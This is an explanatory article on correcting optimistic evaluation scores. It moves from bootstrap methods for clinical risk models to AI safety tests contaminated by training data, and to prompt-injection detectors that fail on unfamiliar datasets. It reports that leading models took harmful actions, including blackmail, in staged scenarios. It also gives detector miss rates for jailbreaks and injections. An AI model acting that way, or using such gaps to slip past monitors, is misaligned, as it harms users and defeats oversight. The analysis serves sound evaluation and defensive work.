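# Correcting AI safety scores when the model has already seen the test data

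## What optimism is and how it enters a safety score

In the statistics of prediction, optimism is the amount by which a model performs better on the data used to build it than it will on new cases. Medical statisticians worry about it because doctors act on risk scores, and inflated test results can lead them to treat the wrong patients. Developers of AI language models have the same problem when they test a model's safety with prompts that were in its training data. Optimism is harder to correct in these models because outsiders rarely know what the training data contained, and retraining a large model to check would be very expensive.

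### A risk score and its own patients

In *Correcting for Optimistic Prediction in Small Data Sets*, Smith, Seaman and colleagues (2014) used Scottish hospital records of first pregnancies to build a score for identifying which women in labour were likely to need an emergency caesarean. Their formula calculated each woman's probability from her age and height, the week of pregnancy, and the baby's sex and birth weight percentile. They judged the formula by its C statistic. This is calculated by pairing every woman who had the operation with every woman who did not, then finding the proportion of pairs in which the formula gave the higher risk to the woman who had it. Random guessing scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect formula scores 1.

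Optimism is easiest to see in small studies, so Smith and colleagues split their records into 150 sets of about 128 women and fitted the formula separately to each set. The C statistic averaged 0.741 when each formula was tested on the women whose records were used to fit it, and 0.681 when it was tested on the women in all the other sets.

The 0.741 is the *apparent performance*, the score on data that was also used to build the model. The 0.681 estimates the expected performance on new cases from the same population. Optimism is the first figure minus the second, here 0.060. A formula with no predictive value would score 0.5, so optimism makes up about a quarter of the apparent gain over a coin toss. If the formula had done worse on women in another country, some of the drop might have come from differences between the two populations, and that part would not be optimism.

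Optimism is caused by overfitting, in which the formula picks up chance patterns in the particular patients along with the real pattern. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show this by fitting a model of death after injury with four real predictors and ten that were pure noise. Fitted to all 20,207 patients, the model had a C statistic of 0.815. In small samples, the apparent C statistic ranged from 0.7 to just under 1. The optimism shrank as the samples grew and was nearly zero in very large ones.

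Language models train on vastly more data than the 14-predictor formula in that last result, but their scores can still be optimistic because a large model can memorise individual texts. The formula had no room to store individual patients. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, searched the training data of seven models for items from 13 benchmarks (standard test sets). Even a single occurrence in the training data mattered, and where there was still room to improve, larger models gained more than smaller ones from having seen the items.

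Medical researchers, at least, routinely check for optimism. Under the TRIPOD reporting guideline, *Transparent reporting of a multivariable prediction model for individual prognosis or diagnosis*, researchers should quantify optimism whenever they develop a new model. Their tools include the bootstrap estimators compared in *Re-evaluation of the comparative effectiveness of bootstrap-based optimism correction methods* (Iba, Shinozaki and colleagues, 2021).

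### What a safety evaluation measures

A language model is a program that produces text in response to text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, they run billions or trillions of examples, mostly from the internet, through the model and adjust its internal connections until it has absorbed a broad base of information. This takes weeks or months. In post-training, or fine-tuning, they use smaller and more carefully chosen material, giving the model example answers to imitate or rewarding good outputs and penalizing bad ones. Developers use this stage to teach a model to decline dangerous requests.

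The simplest measure in safety evaluations is the *refusal rate*, the share of harmful requests that a model declines. JailbreakBench, a public test, has 100 harmful prompts on subjects such as tampering with voting machines. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reports that such refusal rates go directly into the model cards that developers publish. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (2025) describes SORRY-Bench, which has 440 prompts across 44 categories of harm. Safety evaluations also test truthfulness with questions that invite a popular misconception, as in the well-known TruthfulQA.

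Other evaluations give the model a job to do in a staged scenario, with an opportunity to misbehave. Researchers report on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that leading models took harmful actions in scenarios involving blackmail, corporate espionage and murder. *Guard models* are separate classifiers that label prompts or answers as safe or unsafe, and their score is how often the label is right.

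### How test prompts get into training data

Researchers publish their test prompts so that others can repeat the test, which puts the prompts where developers look for training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists the usual ways test items get into that data. A crawler copies the online repository that holds the test. Blog posts and teaching materials repeat the items, often reworded. Someone compiles a fine-tuning set with questions modelled on the test. Some developers deliberately include test items to climb a leaderboard.

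Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on an undisclosed mix of public web pages, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models, according to their *System Card* (2026). Anthropic adds on its Transparency Hub that the mix may include feedback, bug reports and data that users have explicitly permitted for training. A test prompt that a researcher types into a chat window could enter the training data that way.

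A safety score can also become optimistic without any copying of test data. The people who write safety training data think about the same dangers as the people who write safety tests, and the two groups may well be colleagues. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used findings from its red team, the experts who attack a model to find its weaknesses, to improve both its benchmarks and its safety fine-tuning data. Training and test data for guard models can also come from the same source. *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment* (2026) describes WildGuardMix, a dataset from a single institute with nearly 87,000 examples for training a guard model and 1,725 for testing one.

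*Overlap* means that test items, or close copies of them, are present in the training data. The AI literature calls this contamination, and Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026), in *Benchmark Contamination*, divide it into five types. *Exposure* means that a particular model was trained on overlapping data. Meta cleaned its fine-tuning data by looking for exact matches with benchmark prompts, a method that misses close copies such as paraphrases. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) notes that after developers delete the original questions, rewordings, discussions and synthetic data derived from them can remain. Cheng, Chang and Wu (2025), in *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models*, call overlap currently inevitable.

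### The mixture formula

In the caesarean study every patient used for the apparent score had also gone into the model. A safety test is usually a mixture. Call an item "seen" if it, or a close copy, was in the training data, and let *p* be the share of seen items. Then

reported score = *p* × (score on seen items) + (1 − *p*) × (score on unseen items).

If the seen items are exactly as hard as the others, a model without exposure would get the unseen score on the whole test. Subtracting that from the reported score leaves

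optimism = *p* × (score on seen items − score on unseen items).

Setting *p* to 1 gives back the clinical case.

Now take a test of 400 harmful prompts, about the size of SORRY-Bench, and suppose that 30% of them were in the training data. The model refuses 99% of the seen prompts and 90% of the unseen ones. On average the counts come out like this:

| | Prompts | Refusals | Failures | Refusal rate |
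|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seen | 120 | 118.8 | 1.2 | 99% |
| Unseen | 280 | 252 | 28 | 90% |
| Reported result | 400 | 370.8 | 29.2 | 92.7% |
| Same test without exposure | 400 | 360 | 40 | 90% |

The important figure is how often the model goes along with a harmful request. The true rate is 10%, but the published rate is 7.3%, which leaves out 27% of the failures. Few readers of a model card would worry about the same error if it were described as 2.7 percentage points of optimism.

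This hidden share equals *p* × (1 − failure rate on seen items ÷ failure rate on unseen items). It depends on the ratio of the two failure rates, so it does not shrink when a safer model lowers both by the same factor. If the model were ten times safer, refusing 99.9% of seen prompts and 99% of unseen ones, the optimism would fall to 0.27 points, but the hidden share would still be 27%. With 400 prompts, chance alone gives the original model's reported score a margin of error of about 2.5 points either side, roughly as large as its optimism. A test of 4,000 prompts would narrow that margin but not reduce the optimism.

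Singh and colleagues use the same subtraction on real models. Their "estimated performance gain" is the score on the whole benchmark minus the score on the items with no detected overlap. Meta calculated it for Llama 3, on tests of ability rather than safety, and the gain depended on more than *p*. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, 85% of the items overlapped and the largest model's estimated gain was 14.3 points. On Natural Questions, 52% overlapped and the gain was 0.8 points. Dividing each gain by the share of items that overlapped gives a difference between seen and unseen items of about 17 points on HellaSwag and 1.5 on Natural Questions. Meta chose the overlap threshold that gave the largest significant gain, so these figures tend to be too high.

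### When the seen items are not typical

The formula assumes that seen and unseen items are equally hard, but there are good reasons to doubt this. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy items are more likely to appear word for word in training data, because hard ones come from specialists and circulate less. Suppose that the 120 seen prompts in the example above were easy, and that the model would have refused 96% of them without exposure. It would then have scored 91.8% on the whole test without exposure, making the real optimism 0.9 points. The formula would still give 2.7 points, three times the real value.

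For safety prompts, the bias could equally go in the opposite direction. One collection in the benchmark survey consists of 1,405 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) from Reddit, Discord and other public places, which had high success rates against major models. People share the attacks that work, so the prompts in wide circulation may be the hard ones. If they are, the formula gives too small a figure. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that such comparisons show only a correlation.

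Exposure might even lower a safety score. In a small experiment reported in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, aithos wrote 200 rewordings of a published scenario that tempts a model into insider trading. Llama 3.3 made the illegal trade in more than 85% of runs on the published wording and almost never on much shorter versions. That would be negative optimism if exposure were the cause. But some older models, whose training data predate the prompt's publication, also did worse on versions close to the original, so the wording itself may cause the failures.

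### Exposure is not a fault in itself

Safety training should include harmful requests, because a model learns to refuse them by practising on them, and the closer the practice is to what people really ask, the better. If training on a set of prompts raises refusals just as much on prompts outside the set, the optimism is zero, however heavy the exposure. Angulo and colleagues similarly write that prior access becomes contamination only if it lets a system reach the score by some means other than the ability being tested.

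The 92.7% in the example accurately describes how the model handles those 400 prompts, and anyone who cared only about those prompts could use it without correction. The mistake is to read it as evidence about the next 400 prompts, which real users will write.

### Three levels of access

How far an evaluator can correct that mistake depends on what they have access to. *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) sorts models into white-box, grey-box and black-box by how much outsiders know about their workings and training data. For correcting a score, sorting by what the evaluator can do is more useful.

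An evaluator is in the strongest position when they can *refit the model*, which means repeating the whole model-building procedure on a different sample of the data. They can then measure directly how much of a score comes from having used the test cases. Smith and colleagues refitted each of their formulas 200 times. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the cost of developing a leading AI system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars, so refitting one 200 times would cost tens of billions.

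An evaluator who *knows the training data but cannot refit* the model can search the data for the test items, sort the items into seen and unseen, and apply the mixture formula, which depends on its assumption about difficulty. Developers are in this position with their own large models, and everyone else is in it with models such as OLMo, whose training data are public.

Most outside evaluators of commercial models *see only outputs*. They have neither *p* nor the two separate scores, so they must infer exposure from the model's answers. Finding no contamination this way is weak evidence that there was none. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends treating "no contamination detected" as a result limited by the evaluator's method and access, not as proof that the training data were clean.

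## Clinical risk models: correcting optimism by refitting on resampled patients

Most clinical risk scores come from logistic regression, which gives each predictor a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the total into a probability. Fitting one to a few thousand patients takes a computer well under a second, so statisticians can refit it as often as they like. Iba and colleagues compared three ways of correcting for optimism, all of which refit the model on resampled patients. The corrections work well for ordinary risk scores with enough data but can fail badly for a model that memorises its cases.

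### Two models of death after a heart attack

GUSTO-I was a trial of four treatments for heart attack. Iba and colleagues used the 2,188 patients in its western region, 6.2% of whom died within 30 days, to build two models that predict those deaths. One used eight predictors, including age over 65, low blood pressure and shock. The other used 17, adding predictors such as height, smoking and family history.

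They scored both by the C statistic, which here is the share of pairs, each with one patient who died and one who survived, that the model ranked correctly, with ties counting half. Machine-learning papers usually call it the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of deaths a doctor would correctly flag against the share of survivors the doctor would wrongly flag, as the threshold for raising an alarm falls.

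For ordinary logistic regression the results were:

| C statistic | 8 predictors | 17 predictors |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 0.819 | 0.832 |
| Harrell's correction | 0.810 | 0.811 |
| .632 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| .632+ | 0.810 | 0.810 |

The larger model's apparent performance is better by 0.013, but this advantage disappears after correction, whichever method one uses. The nine extra predictors mostly helped the model fit these particular patients.

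### Holding patients back

The simplest correction is to split the patients at random into two groups, often of equal size, then build the model on one group and score it on the other. Doctors like the method because it is easy to understand, but it wastes data.

In *Events per variable (EPV) and the relative performance of different strategies*, Austin and Steyerberg drew small samples from the records of 16,237 Canadian patients admitted for heart failure. They fitted a model with ten predictors to each sample and tested it on all the remaining patients. Studies like this describe sample size by *events per variable*, the number of deaths (or survivors, if there are fewer of them) divided by the number of predictors. At 10 events per variable, the C statistic averaged 0.763 on the patients used for fitting and 0.725 on the rest.

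Splitting the sample in half gave estimates that were too low by 0.034 at 5 events per variable and by 0.009 at 20. When Austin and Steyerberg replotted the split-sample results as if each study had only half its patients, the curve nearly coincided with the one for the bootstrap correction described below. Withholding half of the patients for testing therefore hurt bias and precision about as much as discarding them would have. The split-sample estimates had an even larger average squared error than the uncorrected apparent score.

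Iparragirre, Barrio and Rodríguez-Álvarez (2019), in *On the optimism correction of the area under the receiver operating characteristic*, found no such downward bias in their simulations. The two results are compatible because the studies measured the split-sample score against different models' performance. Iparragirre and colleagues compared it with the true performance of the model built on half the data, which it estimates fairly. Austin and Steyerberg compared it with the performance of the model built on all the patients, which is better because that model had more data to learn from. The bias appears when researchers test the half-sample model and then report its score as the full model's. Split-sample scores also varied most from sample to sample in both studies.

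Withholding patients for testing is a drawback for clinical risk models because patients are scarce. A language model developer who withholds a few thousand prompts loses almost nothing from a training set of trillions of words. The harder task is keeping copies of those prompts from entering the training set by another route.

*Cross-validation* wastes less data. Researchers divide the patients into, say, ten groups, or folds. They build the model on nine folds, score it on the tenth, and repeat until each fold has served once as the test. They then average the ten scores to get the estimate. Repeating the whole procedure with new random folds makes the estimate steadier, and Iparragirre and colleagues recommend this version along with the bootstrap. Steyerberg, Harrell and colleagues tested the methods in *Internal validation of predictive models* (2001), using samples from the 40,830 GUSTO-I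 patients. They found that cross-validation with 10% of the sample held out at a time had low bias and low variability but did not suit every performance measure, and they preferred the bootstrap.

In the extreme version, leave-one-out, each fold is a single patient. The C statistic compares pairs of patients, so researchers have to pool predictions from different fits, which can distort the result. For example, suppose a worthless model assigns everyone the death rate of the patients it was built on. Leaving out a patient who died lowers that rate slightly, and leaving out a survivor raises it. Every patient who died therefore gets a lower risk than every survivor, and the C statistic comes out as 0 when it should be 0.5. In simulations by Iparragirre and colleagues, every correction except leave-one-out had only a small bias.

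### Harrell's bootstrap correction

The bootstrap uses every patient for both fitting and testing. A bootstrap sample is a random draw of *n* patients from the original *n*, with replacement, so some patients appear several times and others not at all. The method treats the original patients as the whole population and each bootstrap sample as a study of that population. We can calculate each simulated study's optimism directly because we have the data for its whole population.

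Harrell's correction, the one that clinical researchers use most, has five steps:

1. Build the model on all the patients and calculate its apparent score.
2. Draw a bootstrap sample.
3. Build the model again from scratch on that sample, and score it on the same sample.
4. Score this refitted model on the original patients.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times, average the difference between the two scores, and subtract that average from the apparent score.

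With *B* bootstrap samples, the formula is

corrected score = apparent score − (1/*B*) × Σ (score on own bootstrap sample − score on original patients).

A few hundred repetitions are usually enough. Austin and Steyerberg got essentially identical results from 100 and 500 repetitions at the sample sizes where they tried both. The manual for *pminternal*, a free software package that does these calculations, advises at least 200 (Rhodes, 2025), and Iba and colleagues used 2,000.

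Step 4 can underestimate the optimism because it tests the refitted model mostly on patients who were also in the bootstrap sample. The chance that a bootstrap sample misses a given patient is (1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ, which is close to 1/*e*, or 0.368, unless *n* is tiny. On average, then, the sample includes about 63.2% of the original patients.

### .632 and .632+

Efron (1983), in *Estimating the Error Rate of a Prediction Rule*, proposed an estimator that takes this overlap into account. It scores each refitted model only on the patients its bootstrap sample missed, and averages those scores. This out-of-sample score tends to be too low, because each refit learned from only about 63.2% as many different patients as the real model. The apparent score is too high. Efron combined them:

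.632 estimate = 0.368 × apparent score + 0.632 × out-of-sample score.

The argument for these weights depends on how far the test patients are from the training cases. For apparent performance that distance is zero, because the model is tested on its own training cases. The patients missed by a bootstrap sample tend to be further from that sample than new patients would be from the full one. If errors increase in a straight line with distance, a weighted average of the two scores gives the right score for new patients. Efron and Tibshirani (1997), in *Improvements on Cross-Validation*, checked this assumption in simulations. It was reasonably accurate for a rule that separates two groups with a straight line, but wrong for the nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each new case the label of the most similar training case. That rule makes no errors on its own training cases, and its error rate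 rises steeply as soon as the test case is slightly different.

They designed the .632+ estimator for such rules. It begins with the *no-information score*, written γ, which is what the model would get if the predictors had nothing to do with the outcome. For the C statistic γ is 0.5. The relative overfitting rate is

*R* = (apparent − out-of-sample) ÷ (apparent − γ).

*R* is 0 if the model does as well on the missed patients as on its own, and 1 if it does no better than guessing on them. It sets the weight on the out-of-sample score:

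*w* = 0.632 ÷ (1 − 0.368 × *R*)

.632+ estimate = (1 − *w*) × apparent score + *w* × out-of-sample score.

For a model with an apparent C statistic of 0.80 and an out-of-sample score of 0.70, the .632 estimate is 0.368 × 0.80 + 0.632 × 0.70 = 0.737. For .632+, *R* is 0.10 ÷ 0.30, or one third, so *w* is 0.720 and the estimate is 0.728. The two methods differ by less than 0.01 here because the overfitting is moderate.

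### Every step has to be repeated

These methods are valid only if each refit repeats all of the model building, including any choice of predictors. Suppose a researcher has 20 patients, half of whom died, and 1,000 possible predictors, each of which is really a coin toss. By luck, the best predictor will almost certainly match the outcome in 16 or more of the 20 patients. If the researcher picks that predictor first and then cross-validates it, the model will score 80% or more in the held-out folds. This score is too high because the held-out patients helped to choose the predictor. If the researcher instead chooses a predictor again within each set of training folds, the score will average 50%, the true accuracy of a coin toss.

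Iba and colleagues followed this rule. They built each model in seven ways: ordinary logistic regression, two methods that removed predictors one by one according to a statistical criterion, and four that shrank the weights towards zero to reduce overfitting. Where a method selected predictors or tuned the amount of shrinkage, they repeated that step in every bootstrap sample. Users of the pminternal software likewise supply a function that carries out the entire procedure, including filling in missing data.

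Some steps are hard to put in such a function. Austin and Steyerberg give the example of a researcher who looks at a graph and decides to treat a value as an outlier. Language model development involves many decisions like this. If a team compares several versions of a model on a safety test and releases the best one, a faithful refit would have to repeat both the comparison and the team's judgement.

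### How much optimism is left

The three bootstrap methods agreed on the real heart attack data, but the true score was unknown, so Iba and colleagues simulated patients who resembled those in GUSTO-I, with outcomes generated from a known formula. They varied the events per variable from 3 to 40, the death rate from 6.25% to 50%, the number of predictors and the strength of their effects, giving 80 scenarios. In each scenario they simulated 2,000 studies and tested the models on 500,000 further simulated patients. The C statistic on those patients is the *external* score that the corrections are meant to recover.

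All three corrections worked well with at least 10 events per variable, but they differed in very small studies. In one scenario with eight predictors, 3 events per variable and a death rate of 50%, each study had 48 patients. Ordinary logistic regression had an external C statistic of about 0.67, and its apparent C statistic was 0.14 too high. Harrell's correction and .632 removed most of this excess, but their estimates were still 0.03 to 0.04 too high in small studies of this kind. The .632+ estimate was 0.01 too low.

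For three of the shrinkage methods, however, the .632+ estimates in these small studies varied so much that their typical error was 0.07 to 0.10, compared with 0.05 to 0.08 for the other two corrections. The .632+ method also overcorrected slightly when deaths were rare. Iba and colleagues concluded that the three corrections were generally comparable, with .632+ doing relatively well in small samples except with shrinkage.

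Drawing more bootstrap samples may not remove the remaining bias, as Park and Lee (2026) prove in *Single-fit inference for the realized prediction error of a logistic model* for the case where the number of predictors grows in proportion to the number of patients. More samples average out the random variation between refits, but every refit has the same distortion. It has fewer distinct patients per predictor than the real model, so it overfits differently, and some patients count several times in its apparent score. When the predictors are almost useless and few relative to the number of patients, about 29% of the optimism in the C statistic remains after Harrell's correction. Park and Lee also calculated the limit for 48 combinations of death rate, predictive strength and number of predictors. In all 38 combinations where the bootstrap could be used, the score was still too high after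 Harrell's correction, by up to 0.101.

A corrected score is also less certain than it looks. Takano, Nishida and colleagues (2026) used the same GUSTO-I patients in *Estimand-specific bootstrap confidence intervals after optimism correction for prediction models*. For the 17-predictor model, the confidence interval around the corrected C statistic was 0.072 wide, more than three times the size of the correction. To compute the interval, they drew 1,000 bootstrap samples and resampled each one 100 times, which required about 100,000 refits.

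A hospital wants an interval for how well its one model will perform, but some older methods give an interval for the average performance of all the models that the same procedure might have produced. The difference hardly matters for the C statistic in large samples, but it matters a great deal for calibration, which is whether predicted risks match actual death rates. For the 17-predictor model, one older calibration interval ran from 0.877 to 0.924, apparently ruling out the ideal value of 1, while the interval for the model itself ran from 0.755 to 1.053. In simulations with plenty of data, the older method's "95%" intervals for calibration contained the fitted model's true value only about 15–20% of the time.

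### A model that memorises every case

A model that stores every training case with its outcome, and guesses on new cases, has an apparent accuracy of 1.00. If the two outcomes are equally common, its true accuracy is 0.50, so the optimism is 0.50. This example uses accuracy because it is simpler than the C statistic, and the corrections work the same way for both.

Harrell's correction goes wrong at step 4. Each refitted model scores 1.00 on its own bootstrap sample. On the original cases, it is right on the 63.2% that appear in that sample and on half of the rest, for an accuracy of 0.632 + 0.368 × 0.50 = 0.816. The estimated optimism is 1.00 − 0.816 = 0.184, so the corrected accuracy is also 0.816. The model's true accuracy is 0.50, so the method has removed little more than a third of the optimism.

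The .632 estimate is 0.368 × 1.00 + 0.632 × 0.50 = 0.684. With .632+, *R* is 1, so all the weight goes to the out-of-sample score and the estimate is 0.50, which is correct.

Efron and Tibshirani use essentially this example, which they credit to Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone (1984), to explain why .632 needed improving. They also simulated it, using the nearest-neighbour rule on 20 cases whose predictors were pure noise. Converted from error rates to accuracy, the average estimates were 0.820 for a bootstrap optimism correction, 0.680 for .632 and 0.561 for .632+. The .632+ average is above 0.50 because they capped the estimated error at the no-information rate, so unlucky samples could no longer cancel out lucky ones. Plain five-fold cross-validation averaged 0.492, very close to the true 0.50, although individual estimates varied a lot.

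It would be easy to conclude that .632+ solves the problem. But it gets the right answer here only because the model has no skill at all. Suppose instead that the model memorises its training cases and is right 90% of the time on new ones. If its refits are just as good on new cases, the estimates are:

| Estimate of accuracy | True accuracy 0.50 | True accuracy 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent | 1.000 | 1.000 |
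| Harrell's correction | 0.816 | 0.963 |
| .632 | 0.684 | 0.937 |
| .632+ | 0.500 | 0.932 |
| Out-of-sample cases only | 0.500 | 0.900 |

For the better model, *R* is only 0.2 because 0.90 is far above chance, so the apparent score keeps nearly a third of the weight. The .632+ estimate then implies a failure rate of 6.8%, and Harrell's correction implies 3.7%, when the real rate is 10%. A safety classifier is much more likely to resemble this model than the one that guesses.

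A model that memorises perfectly has an apparent score of 1.00 whatever its real ability, so that score can't be used to predict how it will do on new cases. Any corrected estimate that gives weight to the apparent score will be too high. For models that can memorise, the sound approach is to score them only on cases they have not seen, as cross-validation does.

Even that fails if the data contain near-duplicates. Suppose every case in the first example has one near-duplicate with the same outcome, and the model recognises duplicates. When a bootstrap sample misses a case, it still includes the duplicate 63.2% of the time, so the out-of-sample accuracy rises from 0.50 to 0.816. In ten-fold cross-validation, the duplicate is in the training folds about 90% of the time, and the accuracy is about 0.95. Researchers have to keep near-duplicates in the same fold or leave out whole data sources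 at a time.

### Why this cannot be done to a finished language model

The first obstacle is the cost of refitting. Iba and colleagues needed 4 million refits for each scenario, and no developer could afford to refit a leading language model even 200 times. Repeating only the fine-tuning stage would cost less, but every refit would then start from a model already trained on any test prompts in the pretraining data, so the correction would not account for them.

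Even with unlimited money, the clinical methods would not fit this problem. Harrell's correction starts from a score on the training sample, but a safety test usually mixes seen and unseen prompts. The clinical methods have no term for the share of seen items (*p* in the mixture formula).

Calculating the out-of-sample score also requires knowing which cases each refit left out. The statistician who drew the bootstrap samples knows this, but an outside evaluator of a commercial model doesn't know which test prompts were in its training data. Even a developer who searches that data may count a prompt as unseen when the data contains a paraphrase of it.

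There are ways to correct for optimism without refitting. Park and Lee developed one for logistic regression. In a fitted model, each patient's own outcome pulls that patient's risk score in the right direction, up for those who died and down for those who survived. Their method pushes each score back:

adjusted score = fitted score + λ × (predicted probability − outcome),

where the outcome is 1 for death and 0 for survival, and the scores are on the scale that the model uses before converting them to probabilities. If λ is 1 and the model gave a patient who died a 70% risk, the adjusted risk is about 63%. The size of λ comes from the ratio of predictors to patients. If *d* is a patient's predicted probability times one minus that probability, then λ is the number that makes the average of λ*d* ÷ (1 + λ*d*) equal to that ratio. Performance calculated from the adjusted scores is then close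 to the real performance on new patients, given enough data.

The proof covers normally distributed predictors and some other kinds, and Park and Lee show that the method can be biased outside those conditions. The method also requires the training data and fewer predictors than patients. Park and Lee's second method, for logistic models with shrinkage, approximates the effect of leaving out each patient in turn. It uses a square table with one row and one column for each weight. For a language model with a billion weights, that table would have 10¹⁸ entries, and no one has proved that the approximation would hold.

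### Resampling the test items

Evaluators of language models also use the bootstrap, but usually to estimate a score's uncertainty rather than to correct its optimism. They keep the model fixed, draw test questions at random with replacement, and recalculate the score thousands of times. The spread of the results gives a confidence interval, which indicates how much the score might have changed with a different selection of questions of the same kind.

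Resampling the test questions without refitting the model removes no optimism. Harrell's formula estimates optimism as the average difference between a refitted model's score on its own bootstrap sample and its score on the original cases. Without refitting, the share of right answers is on average the same in the resamples as in the original test, so the estimated optimism is zero, even if the model has memorised every question.

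In the earlier example of 400 harmful prompts, where exposure raised the refusal rate from 90% to 92.7%, each resample also contains about 30% seen prompts. The 95% interval is therefore centred on the inflated score and runs from roughly 90.1% to 95.3%. With 4,000 prompts and the same share of seen ones, it would narrow to between 91.9% and 93.5%, making an evaluator more confident in a range that excludes the true rate of 90%.

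*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) studies how language models reason when the length of their answers is limited. It compares methods using 4,000 bootstrap samples of questions while keeping the fitted predictors fixed, and states that it does this "without retraining or correcting training-score optimism".

Work that applies Harrell's correction, .632 or .632+ by name to a language model's score or a safety evaluation is hard to find, if it exists. The closest method may be SIREN, from *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026). It addresses the winner's curse, the optimism that arises when developers tune many versions of a system on a benchmark and report the best. After tuning, SIREN freezes a shortlist of versions. It then repeatedly splits the test items, using one part to choose a version and the other to score it, and averages the results. A bootstrap over the items estimates the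 uncertainty, including the uncertainty from choosing a version.

SIREN applies the clinical rule of repeating model-building steps on resampled data, but only to the final selection, which takes little enough compute to repeat. It does not retrain the underlying model. If that model has already seen the benchmark, both parts of every split contain items it has seen, so averaging over more splits will not lower the score.

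## Prompt-attack detectors: leaving out one whole dataset at a time

Some safety tools built around a language model, such as detectors for malicious input, take little compute to retrain, unlike the model itself. Language models increasingly work as agents that read emails, documents and the output of other software. An attacker can plant instructions in that material, which is called *prompt injection*, so developers add detectors that flag malicious input before the agent acts on it.

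In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) tested a kind of detector called a *probe*, a small classifier that takes as input a language model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally while processing a text. On Llama-3.1-8B, the main model in the study, the probe takes 4,096 activations from the last layer at the end of the user's message. It uses logistic regression, the same method used for the heart attack scores, to convert them into a probability that the message is malicious. Each refit of the probe takes minutes and leaves the language model unchanged.

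Fomin compiled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious prompts fall into four categories: requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, prompt injections, and attempts to extract hidden information such as a password. The benign ones include everyday questions, instructions and office emails. Two of the datasets have the same set-up, so Fomin merged them, which left 17 for testing.

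### From hospitals to datasets

Ordinary cross-validation assigns prompts to folds at random, so prompts from every dataset end up in both the training and test folds. Medical researchers had the same problem when they began pooling patients from several studies. Royston, Parmar and Sylvester (2004), in *Construction and validation of a prognostic model across several studies*, wanted to build a single prognostic model for bladder cancer from several independent sets of patients. They proposed *internal-external cross-validation*, which leaves out one study, fits the model on the others, tests it on the omitted study, and repeats until each study has been left out once. Their model predicted the time until an event. Debray, Moons and colleagues (2013), in *A framework for developing, implementing, and evaluating clinical prediction models*, extended the method to yes-or-no outcomes, which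 prompt detectors also predict.

Researchers can also leave out one hospital, region or country at a time. *Developing clinical prediction models* describes HIV models built on data from Côte d'Ivoire, South Africa and Malawi, which researchers tested by leaving out each country in turn. Collins and colleagues tell researchers to repeat the same model-building steps in every round, as with the bootstrap. The model they publish still uses all the data.

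Fomin's *leave-one-dataset-out* test has the same design. For datasets *D*₁ to *D*ₖ, the score on dataset *i* is

LODOᵢ = *M*(*f*₋ᵢ, *D*ᵢ),

where *f*₋ᵢ is the detector refitted on every dataset except *D*ᵢ, and *M* is a measure of performance such as accuracy. The whole test takes 17 refits, far fewer than a clinical bootstrap.

Fomin's main measure is the AUC, or C statistic, calculated here from pairs of one malicious and one benign prompt. A dataset with only one kind of prompt has no such pairs, so Fomin calculates a single AUC from the pooled predictions of all 17 refits and reports accuracy separately for each dataset.

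### What happens on an unfamiliar dataset

For the probe on Llama-3.1-8B the results were:

| Test | AUC |
|---|---|
| Five-fold cross-validation | 0.996 |
| Official test splits of six datasets | 0.997 |
| Whole dataset left out | 0.912 |

The detector ranks 4 pairs in 1,000 the wrong way round in cross-validation and 88 in 1,000 when the dataset is new to it. Fomin repeated the comparison on Gemma-3-27B and two sizes of Qwen-3.5. Cross-validation gave an AUC above 0.99 on all four language models, and leaving out whole datasets lowered it by 0.080 to 0.165.

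Six of the datasets come with an official test split, a set of prompts that their makers reserved for testing. On these, Fomin could compare the detector's accuracy when it had trained on the rest of the dataset with its accuracy when it had trained on none of it:

| Dataset | Malicious share | Accuracy on official split | Accuracy when left out | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% | 25.4 |
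| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% | 18.0 |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% | 16.6 |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% | 1.2 |

The two accuracy columns use different prompts from each dataset, and Deepset's official split has only 116 prompts, so its gap could easily be chance. The large gaps are unlikely to be chance. Mosscap consists entirely of attempts to extract a password, and the share the detector missed rose from 0.5% to 20.6%. Enron consists of office emails, and the false alarm rate rose from 0.8% to 17.4%.

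The cross-validated score gave no way to predict which datasets the detector would do poorly on when they were left out. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain requests for harmful content, but the detector caught 90.8% of those in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench when each dataset was left out. It caught 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, which hides instructions in the output of software tools, but the same kind of detector on the smallest Qwen model caught none of them.

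The AUC of 0.912 averages over all possible thresholds, but a detector that runs on every message can only use thresholds that keep false alarms rare. With the threshold set to flag 3% of benign prompts, the Llama probe caught 55.6% of jailbreaks and 60.4% of indirect injections, which are attacks hidden in outside material. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, it caught about 20% of each.

### Recognising the source

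Six of the 17 datasets in Fomin's collection contain only malicious prompts, and five contain only benign ones. These eleven supply about 61% of the prompts, and for them, anything that identifies the dataset also reveals the label. A detector could label each prompt just by recognizing its dataset and choosing that dataset's more common label. Given the mix of labels in each dataset, it would be right about 90% of the time, but it would have learned nothing about attacks in general and would be useless on a new dataset.

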